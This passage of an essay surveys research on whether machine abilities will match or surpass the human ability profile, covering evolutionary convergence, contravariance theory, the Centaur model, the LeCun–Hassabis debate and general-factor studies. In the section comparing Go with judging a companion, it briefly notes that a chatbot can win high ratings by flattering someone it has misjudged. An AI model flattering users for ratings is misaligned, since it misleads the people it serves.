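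Blount and his co-workers also thawed samples from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. Later samples were more likely than early ones to produce citrate users, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made citrate use more likely to evolve. This is the kind of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

Conway Morris accepts the finding but calls it "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability through plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He is right that the experiment does not show citrate use to be rare in life as a whole. Given enough lineages and enough time, some will find a useful ability. But it is much harder to predict what one particular lineage will be able to do. Eleven populations started from the same ancestor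 as the twelfth, had the same food and changed by the same process, yet they still lack its most valuable ability. Predicting whether machines will match people is hard for the same reason, because it concerns a few particular lineages of machine and one species.

Whether the populations in the experiment converged also depends on how finely one describes the result. All twelve evolved faster growth, but they differed in what they could eat. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of such work, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) found that repeated outcomes are common when defined broadly, for example as changes to the same genes rather than identical mutations. They also concluded that history matters more as lineages grow further apart. This counts against expecting close matches between brains and computers, which had little in common to begin with.

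However, evolution can depend on history and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that many mutations in starving bacteria helped only after certain others had occurred, yet separate populations changed in very similar ways.

### When to expect convergence

Jonathan Losos, who co-wrote the review, thinks biologists gain little by adding more examples to either side. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, he says the useful question is why convergence happens in some cases and not in others. The philosopher Russell Powell takes up a related question in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), where he asks what repeated evolution can tell us about life in general, including life on other planets.

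Powell's answer depends on whether the repetitions are independent. If two lineages inherited the same parts and the same way of growing, that inheritance may explain why they changed in the same way better than the problem they faced does. Flight in theropods is a doubtful case by this standard. As Conway Morris himself notes, theropods already walked on two legs and had feather-like coverings, so it is not surprising that several of them evolved flight. Ravens and apes are a better case because their forebrains developed along different lines, though both inherited neurons, a basic brain plan and the ability to learn by association. Powell concludes that law-like processes will often produce minds with many humanlike abilities, but he regards the abilities that let each generation build on the culture of the last as contingent and probably very rare.

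Together with the bacteria, this suggests that we should expect two minds to converge only if they face the same problem, work under similar limits, and can each reach the good solutions from where they start. Citrate use, for example, was within reach for only one of the twelve bacterial populations.

Even then, the resemblance may be limited to the features that solve the problem. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera eyes separately, and in both a lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive retina. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap that has no light receptors, which gives each eye a blind spot. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot.

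Forming an image requires something like a lens and a retina, but the wiring can vary. The vertebrate wiring creates a blind spot in each eye, but this does little harm, since one eye usually covers the other's blind spot and the brain fills in the rest. Natural selection has therefore had little effect on the wiring. The same should apply to minds. Two minds that solve the same problem are likely to have the same strengths, since they could not solve it without them. But the problem rules out only harmful weaknesses, so the minds can differ in those that do little harm. An ability profile includes both strengths and weaknesses, so the argument from shared problems supports matching strengths more than matching profiles.

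### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins argued in 2024 that, for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle.

Suppose, for example, that two people each choose at random a whole number from 1 to 1,000 that is divisible by 2. They have 500 to choose from, so they will agree one time in 500. If the number must also be divisible by 3, 5 and 7, only 210, 420, 630 and 840 remain, and they will agree one time in four. The upper limit matters, because without it they would have infinitely many multiples of 210 to choose from. If they had to give the smallest possible answer, they would always agree on 210.

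Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for minimal neural networks, which are the counterpart of the smallest number. They compare two networks layer by layer. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from differences of scale. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and that the units the task uses have a real effect on the next layer. Then, in the earlier of the two layers,

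share of matching units ≥ m / d

where *d* is the number of units in the first network's layer and *m* is the smallest number of units that any network of that design must put to use there to do the task well enough. If a task needs 90 units out of 100, at least 90% of them will match. If it needs 10, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10%. In a further set of theorems, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

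Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the similarities researchers have found between brains and trained networks are "probably mathematically inevitable". This goes beyond what the theorems establish. They cover networks that have similar layered designs, have little or no spare capacity, and do the same hard task. Nobody has shown that a brain meets these conditions, and large trained networks often have considerable spare capacity.

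The theorems also concern inner workings, which two minds could share without having the same abilities. But two systems that solve a task by the same method will tend to fail in the same places, so similar inner workings would make similar weaknesses more likely. Experiments have to settle whether trained networks come to represent the world alike, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds.

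### Do the conditions hold for machines?

Every animal and microbe in these examples evolved by natural selection. The examples show that a single process can produce similar results from different starting points, but not, by themselves, that engineered optimisation would produce those results too. Whether the argument extends to machines therefore depends on whether the three conditions hold for them.

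Machines and people face some of the same problems. A robot that folds shirts has to deal with the same cloth and gravity as a person, and an image classifier has to recognise a cat from many angles and in many kinds of light. A language model, however, learns about cloth and cats mainly from what people write about them. If shared problems produce similar minds, human and machine intelligence should converge only in the abilities for which the problems are shared.

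The limits on people and machines differ much more. Griffiths's three constraints, on time, computation and communication, are looser for machines than for people. Under the contravariance principle, looser limits should make machines less like people, just as raising the upper limit in the number game gives the players more to choose from. Small models on phones and robots have tighter limits, so they might have more in common with brains than the largest systems do.

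Machines can reach some solutions more easily than animals can. Gradient descent does not depend on helpful mutations, and engineers can discard a design and start again, which evolution cannot do with the vertebrate eye. Most importantly, language models can learn existing solutions from human text.

This last advantage makes human and machine abilities more likely to converge, but it weakens the evidence that shared problems are the cause. Conway Morris mentions that *Phytophthora*, the group of organisms that includes potato blight, resembles fungi partly because its ancestors picked up genes from fungi. We can't infer much from that part of the resemblance about whether its way of life would have produced the same traits anyway. A language model that reasons like a person may likewise do so because it was trained on human writing.

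A fairer test needs a machine that learns without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that human experts had worked out, and later preferred variations that they seldom played. It learned only late in training about ladders, a way of capturing stones that beginners usually meet in their first lessons. Self-play is very different from how people learn Go, yet it led to many of the same solutions, though in a different order and with some new ones.

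Go is a nearly ideal case for convergence because a person and a program play by the same rules with the same aim. The problems are less alike for an ability such as judging what a companion wants. People's ancestors depended on their companions for food and safety, whereas a chatbot can get a high rating by flattering someone it has misjudged.

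## The case that engineers can copy or surpass the whole human profile

Engineers can identify a weakness and set about fixing it, which natural selection cannot do. For years, the wiring in most digital camera sensors sat in front of the light-sensitive layer, as it does in the vertebrate eye, and blocked some of the light. Engineers then built sensors with the wiring behind that layer, while vertebrates still have the old layout after some 500 million years. Similarly, once the makers of a chatbot notice that it flatters people, they can change what they reward.

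This advantage might let engineers copy the human profile, with all its strengths and weaknesses, or cover it by building a machine at least as good as people at everything. An exact copy of a person would also cover that person, because it would match them on every ability, but a near copy might not. For example, the "same profile" machine in the earlier table of invented scores is 2 points behind the person at judging a scene. Engineers could also cover people without copying them, by improving the machine only where it is behind. To copy people, they would also have to make it worse where it is ahead.

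### Learning from everyone's writing

Language models are already partial copies of people, because their makers train them to imitate human text. For this reason, Karpathy has called them "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, in an interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025). He thinks imitation starts machines at a different point from animals in the space of possible minds, but that engineers could and should make them more animal-like over time.

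Imitation carries over errors as well as abilities. Suppose 70% of the texts that contain a certain sum give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, because it does badly on the texts that contain the mistake. Pretraining therefore favours the model that repeats the error as often as people make it. Habits carry over too. Karpathy found that coding assistants kept misunderstanding an unusual program of his because they had too much memory of how people typically write such things.

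Mistakes in human text need not limit what a model trained on it can do. A text often contains clues to how careful its writer was, and a model can use these clues to learn to predict both careful and careless writers. Later training can then make the model favour careful answers.

Imitating millions of people also gives a model a breadth that no person has. Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a poet each score 90 in their own field and 20 in the other two. A model that could imitate each of them perfectly would score 90 in all three. It would match or beat each person in every field, but its flat profile would differ from each of their sharply peaked ones by an average of 47 points across the three fields. Real models fall well short of perfect imitation, but the better a machine imitates a large and varied group, the less its profile may resemble that of any single member.

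### A model trained to choose like people

Centaur is a more deliberate attempt to copy human behaviour. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The collection contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, such as repeated choices between two slot machines with different payouts. The team left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They calculated the loss only on the participants' responses, so the model was trained to predict what people did, not the wording of the instructions.

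Binz and his co-workers held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments outside the collection. They compared it with the original Llama and with models psychologists had built for particular kinds of task. The scores below are average losses per choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
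| A familiar spaceship game, retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, since e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64. Llama gave it 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

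Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than behaving like a person from the start, so the team also let Centaur play some games alone. In a slot-machine game that measures how people explore, Centaur averaged 54.1 and people averaged 52.8. On the logic questions, according to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to get the same questions right and wrong as people did. This is better evidence of copying than a similar total score would be.

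Other researchers have found behaviour that is much less human. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why good predictions can mislead. In one game, one of two slot machines pays better until the payoffs swap without warning. Guessing that a sensible player will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, because players seldom switch. But a model that played by always repeating its last choice would stay with the same machine after the swap. In some of their runs, Centaur did that. It had predicted the choices in this game better than Llama, but Llama adapted better when it played.

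That test is weaker evidence because its choices came from a standard learning formula, not from people. But Namazova and colleagues found similar problems when they compared Centaur with human data. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur, playing alone, did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game, using a different measure. Centaur also made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that was new to it, where players have to notice that a hidden rule has changed.

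*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tests Centaur with altered instructions on the four tasks where it fits people best. In one condition, the instructions were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not do so, and still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the list of earlier choices, it still beat those models on two. It did better with the real instructions, so it does use them to some extent. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether responses tend to repeat or alternate. People do have such tendencies, but a model can use them to predict choices without being able to do the task.

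Training Llama on human choices to produce Centaur did not give it a human memory, and this is the result that matters most for ability profiles. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) describes the doubts of several cognitive scientists, including Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol. O'Grady reports that Bowers and his colleagues used a simple memory test and found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects more generally that the basic limits of human cognition do not constrain the model. Someone who wanted to copy the whole human profile would have to build in those limits, or train for them, one by one.

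Commercial training tends to do the opposite. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The comparison used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 208,000 participants. In almost every case, the further training made the model worse at predicting what people did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. But for instruction-following versions of Qwen, a family of open models, the effect grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

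The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that developers then replace these with correct answers. If so, the same training makes models both more capable and less like people. Training can also make models more like people, since training on human choices made Centaur 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people on tasks it had not seen. However, telling the models a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference, so they are better at imitating people in general than specific individuals.

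### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would be the most complete form of copying. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce how its cells affect one another, and run the result as a program. If they captured everything that matters for thinking, the program would have that person's profile, down to a gift for languages or a poor memory for names. Nobody has done this for a human brain or knows how much detail would be enough. If it is possible, then a machine can have a human profile. But the resemblance would come from reusing evolution's design, so it would not show that engineering tends towards the same design on its own.

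Such a copy might not stay exact for long. On faster hardware it would do better at timed puzzles, and without a good robot body it would do very badly at physical tasks such as laundry. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines people scanning their brains into computers and then enhancing the result. Each enhancement would take the copy further from the human profile.

Emulation alone is also a poor way to surpass people. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers argues that emulation is not an "extendible method", one that engineers can keep improving to get greater intelligence. A better scan only gives a more faithful copy of the same person. He thinks simulated evolution is a more plausible way to produce minds that can create minds cleverer than themselves.

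### What evolution's success implies for engineers

Writers on superintelligence usually mean a machine that surpasses humans across the range of human abilities, rather than one that copies the human mind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard in 1965, which Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, while Bostrom's "virtually" allows a few exceptions. Neither definition requires the machine to have the same relative strengths and weaknesses as a human.

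Chalmers and others have argued from evolution that machines can at least reach the human level. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight. Engineers have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and faster.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, by Shulman and Bostrom, points out a flaw in this argument. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Anyone who wonders how hard it was must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on every second planet. We may therefore learn very little from our own existence about how hard it is to produce minds like ours.

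Other clever animals help with this problem because, unlike human intelligence, theirs wasn't needed for anyone to ask the question. Carl Shulman notes in slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. This suggests that evolution can reach their level fairly easily once it has such an ancestor. But the remaining step to human intelligence may have been hard, or the ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

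Even if the step was easy, rerunning evolution on a computer might be too expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, according to the Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, that computers would need more than another century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match all the computation in the evolution of intelligence. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.)

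Today's engineers avoid much of this difficulty because they don't start from nothing. Human intelligence may have been a one-in-a-trillion accident, but now that it exists, engineers can study brains and train machines on what people have written.

At best, the argument from evolution shows that human abilities are attainable. It doesn't show which ones engineers will reach first, or whether they will leave some out because nobody will pay for them. But if each ability is attainable separately, engineers may be able to cover them all by combining systems. If one program is better at mathematics and another at judging people, a system that sends each question to the right program will match the better program in both areas. It would not need to be a single general learner of the kind that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks possible. But it would need to recognise which program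 to use, and some tasks require several abilities at once.

### The growing frontier

*The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) includes a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo of how AI might come to match or surpass the whole range of human abilities. As Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who coined the phrase "jagged frontier", explains it, human abilities stay roughly where they are while those of AI grow quickly and unevenly, until AI surpasses people even where it is weakest. AI may still be worse at running vending machines than at mathematics, but that no longer matters much if it runs them better than any person.

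Laboratories can speed this up by working on whatever is holding their systems back. Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical systems, noticed that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Mollick applies the term to AI. He thinks that mathematics was a reverse salient, and that it improved quickly once it had become an obvious barrier. Image generation was another. Language models could already summarise a book for a slide presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released an image model that could draw a whole slide with legible text, AI-made presentations improved suddenly, although the summarising had hardly changed.

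Mollick nevertheless doubts that machines will ever be able to do every task humans can. His main example is memory. Language models do not permanently learn from the tasks they perform, and he suspects that this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. He cites an attempt to map AI abilities, which showed rapid improvement in reading, mathematics and reasoning but almost none in memory. A model with this weakness could be superhuman at many things and still struggle with a job that a new employee learns in a month.

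Mollick also argues that a small gap can prevent a machine from taking over a whole task. In one study, GPT-4.1 helped a team reproduce and update twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about twelve person-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but people still had to step in. This example is better evidence about automation than about ability, though, since giving the model an email account might solve part of the problem. His other cases include the time it takes to run clinical trials, which would remain even if a machine could do everything people can.

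### Lead and scatter

Pueyo's picture and Mollick's doubts can both be expressed in a simple model. Suppose that a machine leads people by *L* points on average, and that its lead on each ability varies around *L* with a standard deviation of *s*. A negative lead means that people are ahead. If the leads follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, the chance that the machine leads on all of *n* abilities is

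P(coverage) = Φ(L/s)ⁿ

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. When *L* equals *s*, for instance, the machine has an 84% chance of leading on any one ability, and 0.84 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.18.

| Average lead | Chance of leading on all of 10 abilities | Chance of leading on all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
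| L = s | 18% | almost 0 |
| L = 2s | 79% | 10% |
| L = 3s | 99% | 87% |

A machine that is level with people on average will almost certainly be behind at something, but one with a large enough lead can be very uneven and still cover them. Only the ratio of *L* to *s* matters, so doubling both would not change the machine's chance of covering people. Suppose *L* and *s* are both 10 points now, and some years later *L* has risen to 30 and *s* to 15. The machine has become more uneven, yet its chance of covering people on ten abilities has risen from 18% to 79%. The expected gap between its scores and theirs has also grown, from about 12 points to about 30, so the two profiles have moved further apart.

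A mind may have a very long list of abilities, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, and in the model a longer list makes coverage harder. For an even chance of coverage, *L* must be about 1.5 times *s* with ten abilities, 2.5 times with a hundred and 3.2 times with a thousand. Going from ten abilities to a thousand therefore only about doubles the lead the machine needs.

Work on reverse salients, the abilities where a machine lags, changes the odds of covering the whole human profile because the machine's leads no longer depend on chance. Suppose a machine is ahead of humans on nine abilities and 8 points behind on the tenth. Adding one point to each ability would leave it 7 points behind on the tenth, while adding all ten points to the tenth would put it 2 points ahead there and give it the lead on all ten. This works only for weaknesses that engineers know about and can measure, and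 a fix aimed at one test may not improve the underlying ability.

Several of the model's assumptions could fail. For example, the leads may be correlated, which would make coverage more likely. If they all rose and fell together, the chance of coverage at *L* = *s* would rise from 18% to 84%.

It may also be impossible to measure all leads on one scale. If people score 98% on an easy test of everyday vision, no machine can lead them by more than 2 points. Whether a machine leads also depends on which people it is compared with, since it may be well ahead of the average adult but behind the best surgeon or novelist. The human level can rise too, as people learn to use better tools.

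Finally, the bell curve assumes that every ability benefits from general progress. Mollick worries that some may not, because of obstacles such as the lack of lasting memory. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 5% chance of being blocked by an obstacle that general progress won't remove. The chance that none is blocked is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of coverage can't rise above that, however large *L* becomes, unless someone finds a way past the obstacle.

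## Is any intelligence general?

The earlier calculations showed that a machine's odds of matching people at everything depend on how strongly its abilities are correlated. If one general ability improves all the others, minds with different origins should differ mainly in how much of it they have, and a machine that gained enough of it would match people at most things at about the same time. If abilities are largely separate, minds will normally specialise in whatever their makers or their ancestors' surroundings happened to favour.

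### LeCun and Hassabis

Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". For example, he said people are bad at chess compared with computers because they don't have the memory to explore many lines of play systematically.

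Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every possible environment. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can do this, because it has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He defines a general intelligence as a system whose design would let it learn anything a program could work out, if it had enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

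Hassabis's claim concerns what a mind could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun's concerns what it can do with the resources it has. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as the program. But if the program examined 100 million positions before each move, and the person took a minute over each position, a single move would take 190 years. Two systems that could both learn anything in principle may therefore still have very different strengths. An ability profile records the levels a mind reaches in practice, so LeCun's claim matters more here.

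### Specialised but adaptable machines

A few months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side of the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reject two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. They reply that the range looks wide only because people drew up the list. The second is that people can train for almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reply that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, and practice cannot give people a bat's echolocation.

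The chess example shows that people play worse than machines, but this is weak evidence that human intelligence is specialised, because a mind with no specialism would also lose to a chess program. People did not evolve to play chess, so their ability to learn it supports Hassabis's view.

Goldfeder and his co-authors want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, since a checklist of skills would never be complete. They expect progress to come from a variety of specialised systems, and they favour learning from raw data without human labels and using "world models", which predict how a situation will develop so that a system can plan. They admit that they have not defined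 "useful", although the definition determines which tasks outside the human domain count.

They regard specialisation as the norm, but they do not expect people to keep any particular strength, because an AI that met their definition could learn to do what people can do. They argue for specialisation as a way to build such a system, with one AI folding proteins and another folding laundry, because each will do its own job better.

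Goldfeder and colleagues support this mainly with an argument about limited resources. A system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing for each. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes a system worse at another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design built for that task. They add that some large models send each input to a few specialised parts of the network, which they take as a sign that even general systems need specialisation.

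That last example suggests the objection that a model with specialised parts has the abilities of all of them, like a system that sends each question to the right program. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry might match the specialist if it was specialised internally. But if so, the need for specialisation doesn't limit what a single machine can do.

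The argument from limited resources also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks all need the same groundwork, which takes 5 units of training, and each also needs its own practice. Ten specialists with 10 units each would have 5 left for practice after the groundwork. One general system with all 100 units would do the groundwork once and have 9.5 left for each task, more than any of the specialists. But a specialist with all 100 units would have 95 left for its single task and would easily outperform the general system on it. If the tasks had nothing in common, the general system would gain nothing by combining them.

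### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, as showing that no single learning method works best for every problem. Wolpert's 1996 version concerns learning to answer yes-or-no questions from examples. It shows that every learner gets 50% right on examples it has not seen, averaged over every possible set of answers.

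An example with four mushrooms shows why. One is small and red, one large and red, one small and green, and one large and green. Each is either edible or poisonous, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible worlds. A learner finds out about the first three and has to guess the fourth. Whatever it learns, exactly two worlds fit, one in which the fourth mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The first three mushrooms have eight possible results, so every learner is right in exactly 8 of the 16 worlds. A learner that finds three edible mushrooms and concludes that the fourth is poisonous does just as well, on average over the 16 worlds, as one that concludes that it is edible.

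The catch is the averaging, which gives all 16 worlds equal weight. In six of them, a simple rule holds:

| Rule | Small red | Large red | Small green | Large green (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are edible | edible | edible | edible | edible |
| All are poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| Only red ones are edible | edible | edible | poisonous | poisonous |
| Only green ones are edible | poisonous | poisonous | edible | edible |
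| Only small ones are edible | edible | poisonous | edible | poisonous |
| Only large ones are edible | poisonous | edible | poisonous | edible |

No two rows agree on the first three mushrooms, so a learner that always looks for a simple rule will get the fourth right in all six. It pays for this in the ten other worlds, where it is right in only two. If simple rules hold a share *p* of the time, and the worlds within each group are equally likely, its accuracy is

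p + 0.2(1 − p)

When all 16 worlds are equally likely, *p* is 6/16 and the accuracy is 50%, as the theorem requires. If simple rules hold 90% of the time, the accuracy is 92%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this learner because the worlds are no longer equally likely.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the real world is like this second case. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all strings drawn uniformly at random are noise that no program can shorten by much. The chance that a program could shorten one by 20 or more bits is at most 1 in about 500,000. But when the team used trained networks to compress the correct answers in several real collections of tables and photographs, they often saved a great deal of space, even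 after counting the size of the network.

Neural networks also have an inductive bias towards simple patterns, which helps them well outside the subjects they were designed for. Goldblum and his co-workers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. A network designed for photographs learned to make good predictions from these images, although the positions of the pixels meant nothing. The team also found that GPT-3 gives far higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate than to more complex ones. This bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3 and present even in untrained networks.

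This also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to Hassabis, in which they argue that brains handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Nearly all the others are like the random mushrooms, with nothing to learn, and failing at them does not make a mind specialised in any interesting sense. Most problems that anyone cares about are among the small share that have structure, and people could be general across those.

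But Goldblum and colleagues do not show that one learner will be best at everything. They point out that today's language models cannot learn some simple procedures because they do a limited amount of computing for each input. The argument from limited resources also does not depend on the theorem. How much one ability helps with another is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied for over a century.

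### How to find a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed a single underlying dimension, which he called *g* and which psychologists now often call the general factor. One common way to calculate it has four steps:

1. Give several tests to a group, and rescale the scores so that every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
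2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one member of the group to another. This is the first principal component.
4. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the tests to get the share it explains.

If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the answer is

share explained = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

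With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the first component explains 55% of the variance. With three tests and the same correlation, it explains 67%, and even three unrelated tests give 33%. Using fewer tests therefore makes the general factor look stronger. Factor analysis, a closely related method, excludes variance specific to each test and would give 50% for both sets of correlated tests. Percentages from different studies are thus only roughly comparable.

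A large general factor also need not come from a general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which nobody disputes, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. In a simple version, the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. The scores would show a clear general factor even though the mind has no general ability. Another theory is that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child grows up. For example, reading improves vocabulary, and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

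### People and other animals

In people, the positive correlation between scores on different mental tests is among the most reliable patterns in psychology. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite research that puts the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance. According to Krakauer, general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and a person's level on the factor predicts education, health and performance at work.

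People's scores can still vary a lot from test to test. If the factor explains 45% of the variance in each test, a person's level on it correlates with each score at √0.45, or about 0.67. Someone two standard deviations above average on the factor, which is higher than about 98% of people, should score about 1.3 standard deviations above average on any one test, give or take 0.74. They have a 3.5% chance of scoring below average on a given test. If the rest of the variation is independent from test to test, their chance of scoring below average on at least one of ten tests is about 30%. A general factor therefore makes people's patterns of strengths more alike than chance would, but far from identical.

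Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, dogs, deer and orang-utans. The usual standard for a general factor is not very demanding. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes it as a single factor to which every test contributes positively and which explains more than 30% of the variance. By the formula above, five tests with an average correlation of only 0.125 would reach 30%. Small samples can also produce large factors by chance. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of 19 AI models on five tests, the first component explained more than about 41% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty.

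Judith Burkart and two colleagues reviewed the animal research in 2017 and concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, though researchers still needed to check whether the factor means the same thing as it does in people. They also regarded general intelligence as an evolutionary puzzle. A brain takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and one might expect natural selection to favour less demanding abilities, each dedicated to a problem the animal meets repeatedly. *Arthropod Intelligence?* adds to the puzzle by describing jumping spiders, which have brains that would fit on a pinhead but often behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a vertebrate. A small, specialised brain can apparently produce quite clever behaviour, at least in some situations.

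None of this settles the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, because a general factor describes differences between members of a group. Some people do better than others on most tests, and some dogs do better than other dogs, but this doesn't show that dogs can learn anything computable or that humans have a wide range of abilities.

### Language models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models like people taking a set of tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) used published scores on 27 tasks for 29 models, most of them from 2020 to 2022. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A statistical model with three factors fit the data best, and the team interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning, and the basic skill of predicting text. They concluded that the abilities of language models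 are "not monolithic".

Ilić and Gignac reached a different conclusion with a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge was 0.73, well above the human figure. They found a strong general factor and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

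More recent work has mostly agreed with them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a single large component in the scores behind Epoch's index of overall capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, and Krakauer, using a small sample, found the largest component of all.

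| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
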